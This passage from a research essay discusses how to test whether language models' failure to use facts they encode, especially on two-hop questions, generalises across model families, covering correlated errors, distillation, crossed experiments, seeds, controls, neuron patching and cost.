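which runs from about −17 to 97%. A negative gap would mean that the model's output ranked answers better than the probe did. The gap was statistically significant in each model, but that significance concerns questions, and asking each model more questions would barely narrow this interval. Only more families can do that. If ten families had the same mean and spread, the interval would run from 24 to 56%.

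Even a precise mean would not show that the gap is similar everywhere, because similarity depends on the spread. From three families, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from about 12 to 144 points, so the data fit anything from moderate differences to enormous ones. With ten families and the same spread as before, the prediction for one new family would still run from −14 to 94%. (These intervals assume that gaps follow a normal distribution across families, which nobody can check with three values.)

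A study should also report the gap in both absolute and relative terms, because two families can look alike on one scale and different on the other. For example, rises from 0.20 to 0.30 and from 0.60 to 0.70 are both gaps of ten points, but the relative gap is 50% in the first case and 17% in the second.

### Why families are not independent

Testing more sizes and versions of the same family enlarges a sample but adds little evidence about other families. Developers sometimes build one version directly from another. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) describe two Llama models, one of which adds vision to a text model. When both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 97% of the time. Testing several sizes of Llama can show whether the gap changes with size, but they still count as one family.

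Different model families also make many of the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared 349 models on 12,032 questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on average, against about 13% expected by chance. Sharing a developer or base architecture raised that rate by seven or eight percentage points. More accurate models agreed more often, even after controlling for these factors. Models from different companies can also agree almost completely, as one from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, with no publicly stated connection between them.

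Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts such correlations into an effective sample size. If k models have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they are worth

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent models. Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.391 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, which makes them worth 2.18. However many models one adds at that correlation, the total never exceeds 2.6. Internal measurements do not avoid the problem. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found a correlation of 0.36 between the errors of probes on two models from one family and 0.26 when the models came from different families.

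These correlations are between errors on individual questions, and the sizes of the gaps in different families may be more or less strongly correlated than the errors are. If the gap sizes were as strongly correlated as Kohli's errors, 59 families would provide as much evidence as about 2.5 independent ones, and the lower bound would fall from 95% to roughly 30%.

Shared training text is a serious problem for a claim about language models in general, including ones that developers might train on other text. It doesn't weaken a claim about the families that exist today if the sample is random, because the text is part of what those families are like.

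#### Shared web text and distillation

Most developers draw on the same public web pages, so models from every family may have trouble reversing a fact that those pages state in only one order. Distillation also links models, because a model trained on another's output can pick up its behavior. According to *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026), the instruction data for the diffusion model Dream include responses from GPT-4o and Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5, so even a model with a very different design has learned partly from conventional ones. The paper also lists twelve models that descend from two Qwen models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. One of the twelve is named Nemotron, although its ancestors belong to other families.

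Some of these connections between models are secret. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models. Moonshot makes Kimi, so two of the three main models that Detkov and colleagues tested on two-hop questions may have been trained partly on Claude's outputs. Anthropic says the exchanges mostly targeted reasoning, coding and tool use, so they may have had little effect on how the models use stored facts.

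Distillation does not explain every similarity between models. For each category of fact, Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, looked for a direction in hidden states that separates true from false statements, then compared how these directions were arranged in 14 models. All 91 pairs of models had similar arrangements. Vicidomini had predicted that shared distillation would account for this, but two models trained without a teacher fitted the common pattern better than both distilled families did.

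Researchers can at least try to choose families that are not closely related. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM DNA* that the relationships between models are often undocumented. In a study of 305 language models, they inferred an evolutionary tree from behaviour alone. Taking one model from each distant branch would be better than taking one from each company.

### A crossed experiment

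Released models always differ in several ways at once, so researchers studying what causes the gap have to train their own. In a crossed experiment, they train a model for every combination of the factors they want to compare. Two architectures, two sets of pretraining text and two post-training recipes make eight combinations.

Changing one factor at a time is cheaper but can mislead. Suppose the gap, in percentage points, came out as follows:

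| Architecture | Ordinary text | Text that also uses each fact as a second step |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 40 | 5 |
| Looped transformer | 5 | 5 |

A team that changed only the architecture, using ordinary text, would blame the architecture. A team that changed only the text, using a standard transformer, would blame the text, and a third team with a looped transformer would conclude that text makes no difference. All four results together show that either change is enough. The statistic that reveals this is the interaction, which is the effect of the text in one architecture minus its effect in the other:

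(5 − 5) − (5 − 40) = 35

The numbers are invented, but looping and new training examples have each closed a gap of this kind in small models.

#### Random seeds

A random seed sets a model's starting weights and often the order of its training text, and two runs that differ only in their seed can give quite different scores. An earlier part of *Physics of Language Models* trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, using eight seeds, and benchmark accuracy varied greatly even when the text order was fixed. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) repeated identical training setups three times, and some setups produced a gain in one run and a loss in another. A comparison with one run per architecture therefore cannot separate the effect of the architecture from chance.

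Suppose that seeds alone make the gap vary with a standard deviation of five points. With two architectures, two sets of text and three seeds for each combination, each architecture has six pretraining runs. The 95% margin on the difference between the architectures would be about 7 points. The margin on the interaction would be about 13 points, because it compares groups of only three runs. The experiment could therefore detect the 35-point effect in the example but not a subtle one.

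#### Matched knowledge

We can compare how well models use facts only if they hold the same ones. If one model holds 90% of a set of facts and uses 60% of the set, and another holds 60% and uses 40%, the first has the larger gap (30 points against 20), but both use two thirds of what they hold.

The simplest solution is to test only facts that every model encodes. This favours famous facts, which are also easier to recall, so it may make the gap look smaller than it is. The number of shared facts also drops quickly as models are added. Training all the models on the same invented facts until they recall them equally well avoids both problems, but facts learned in pretraining may behave differently.

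#### Controls that should show no gap

Researchers would need to test every model with the same questions and scoring, and use the same amount of labelled data for probes and outputs. Even then, selecting facts with an imperfect test creates a gap. If a model answers each question correctly half the time, and researchers keep only the facts it got right on one attempt, it will get about half of those right when asked the same questions again. Researchers can measure this effect by repeating the test for whether the model holds each fact, then subtract it from the gap.

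Another control uses invented facts that never appeared in training, with the right answers assigned at random. The model cannot know these facts, so a probe that ranks the right answers above the wrong ones more than half the time is using clues in the wording. The experiment also needs facts that should show a gap, such as those that Zhang and colleagues kept out of two-hop training. Without them, a result of no gap might only mean that the test is too weak to detect one.

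Finally, researchers should write down their measures, layers and predictions before seeing the results. Doing so would have avoided the upward bias in the self-patching scores. Advance predictions are also more informative when they fail, as Vicidomini's prediction about distillation did.

#### Models that already fit part of the design

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, trained a transformer, a state-space model and a modern recurrent network with six seeds each. All 18 models saw the same text in the same order, and the researchers released 73 checkpoints of each. From the 80th training step on, the models' word probabilities correlated at 0.93 or higher, across architectures as well as seeds. This makes it plausible that the models behave similarly in other ways too. But the correlation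 covers ordinary words in ordinary sentences, so the models could easily differ on two-hop questions without lowering it much. The models have at most 169 million weights and trained on only about two billion tokens, so they are probably too small to test on real facts.

Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model that allows a comparison at a more realistic size. In *Olmo Hybrid*, they replaced three quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3 7B with Gated DeltaNet layers, trained the resulting model on up to six trillion tokens with nearly the same recipe as the original, and then applied the Olmo 3 post-training recipe. Testing both models at each training stage would show whether the gap differs between a transformer and a hybrid, and would require no new pretraining.

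The hybrid and Olmo 3 are imperfectly matched. The hybrid's mid-training used a slightly different mixture of text and larger batches, and each architecture had only one pretraining run. The models also differ in what they know. After mid-training, the hybrid scored 43.1% on MMLU Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and Olmo 3 scored 36.6%. Researchers would therefore have to compare how the models use facts that both of them know.

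### What each explanation predicts

A crossed experiment can distinguish the four explanations only if they predict different results. The table gives the expected change in the gap when only one factor changes.

| The only change | Facts do not reach the right layers | Training text limits use | Recall fails | Measurement creates the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same layers run twice | shrinks on two-hop questions | remains for facts never used that way | little change on single facts | no change |
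| Equally many mentions of a fact, in new orders and combinations | little change | shrinks for those facts | little change | no change |
| Post-training rewards recall of other facts | little change | little change | shrinks for stored facts | shrinks only where format or cut-off was the problem |
| Thinking turned on | shrinks on two-hop questions | shrinks if the steps use facts in familiar ways | shrinks on single facts too | no change |
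| Equally difficult tests with the same scoring | remains | remains | remains | disappears |

The test in the second row keeps the number of mentions constant because models recall frequently mentioned facts more easily, whatever the wording. But text that combines facts may lead a standard transformer to store extra copies of them in its upper layers. The gap would then shrink for a reason that also fits the first explanation. Patching could show whether such copies exist.

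The results with looping and meaningless filler suggest that the gap has several causes, so a better experiment would estimate how much of the gap each change removes. The causes would be general if the same changes removed similar proportions of the gap in most families.

### What it means for two models to share a cause

Trott distinguishes five ways in which a mechanism in one model can correspond to a mechanism in another. The two can do the same job, appear at the same point in training, occupy the same position, relate to other parts of the model in the same way, or have the same geometry in the weights. Two mechanisms may correspond in some of these ways but not in others.

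As a test, Trott searched four sizes of Pythia, with nine seeds each, for attention heads that attend to the previous token. Attention heads are the separate units that carry out attention within a layer. In every size, such heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens. But the layer they appeared in varied, even between models that differed only in their seed.

The view that facts do not reach the layers that reason could hold across models that store facts at very different depths, if it says only that a fact becomes available above the layers that combine facts. A version tied to specific layers, such as a fact that sits in layer 30 but is needed in layer 18, may fail in the next model. Dai and colleagues' remedy produced small gains in Llama, but it was applied at depths chosen on Qwen. If depths vary even between seeds, those small gains are weak evidence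 against a shared cause.

#### The same neurons' work in three families

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested three small models from different families, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, on 20 two-hop questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The bridge entity is Simba and the answer is Scar. In 60 attempts at each kind of question, the models got 59 right on the first step alone and all 60 on the second, but only 35 on the combined questions.

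Yavuz took questions that a model answered correctly and selected 12 neurons, individual numbers inside the small networks of its layers. These neurons then received the values they had when the model answered only the first step, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" In most cases the model now preferred Simba to Scar. Because 12 neurons have only 4,096 subsets, Yavuz could test every one to see how many neurons the change required. Seven questions were suitable for all three models:

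| Result on the seven shared questions | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model prefers the bridge entity after patching | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| The same with 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neurons needed, smallest to largest | 4–6 | 1–8 | 1–7 |
| Questions where two separate subsets each suffice | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The same procedure, fixed in advance, has the same effect in three model families. The neurons don't transfer, since a neuron in Qwen has no counterpart in Llama, and Yavuz had to select a new group for every question and model. The models' internal organisation also seems to differ, with more interchangeable groups of neurons in Llama and Gemma than in Qwen. Confidence may explain this difference, because interchangeable groups were more common when a model only narrowly preferred its answer, and Qwen had the strongest preferences on these questions.

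The study also shows why random neurons are not a sufficient control. In a separate test with Qwen3-0.6B, zeroing 12 selected neurons cut the model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions changed nothing, so they apparently held no information about the particular city. In the two-hop experiment, substituting values from an unrelated question produced roughly half of the drop in preference for the right answer, so part of the effect was general disruption unrelated to Simba.

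The study's more basic limit is that it examined only questions that the models answered correctly. It therefore shows that small groups of neurons can disrupt a successful combination of facts, but not why other combinations failed. The effect also appeared in all three model families tested, but even if the families are independent, that supports a lower bound of only 37% on the share of families that show it.

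Applying the method to the failures would be more informative. Researchers could take questions that a model gets wrong although it knows both of the facts they combine, then patch in the state it should have reached and, as a control, unrelated states. If the same type of repair fixed a similar share of failures in many families, and repairs suggested by other explanations did not, that would be strong evidence of a shared cause.

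### Cost and smaller experiments

Pretraining accounts for most of the cost. The smaller design above, with two architectures, two sets of text and three seeds, needs 12 pretraining runs. *Physics of Language Models* puts the cost of one model with eight billion weights at roughly $100,000, so the 12 runs would cost about $1.2 million. Each pretrained model can go through both post-training recipes, so comparing the recipes requires no extra pretraining. Training 59 models would cost about $5.9 million by the same estimate, and they would not be 59 independent families unless each had its own text.

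A large experiment can still be uninformative. The 64-run suite could not rank architectures on two-hop questions, and Allen-Zhu argues that larger runs would only move the problem to three-hop questions. Before paying for larger runs, researchers need a pilot to find questions that the models get right some of the time.

Researchers can do much of this work with small models trained on artificial text. A run with fewer than 100 million weights costs between a hundredth and a thousandth as much as a run with a large model, so they can test every combination with many seeds. They also know exactly how often each fact appeared and in what role, which is impossible with web text. The suite provides some evidence that such results carry over to large models, since its large-model results largely matched the predictions about architectures drawn from small ones. For example, adding Canon layers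 helped transformers at every size.

However, looped models trained to predict every token did poorly, which shows that the training task has to be realistic. Small experiments can show which causes are possible and which combinations are worth testing at full size, but researchers can measure how many real model families have the gap, and how large it is, only by testing released models.
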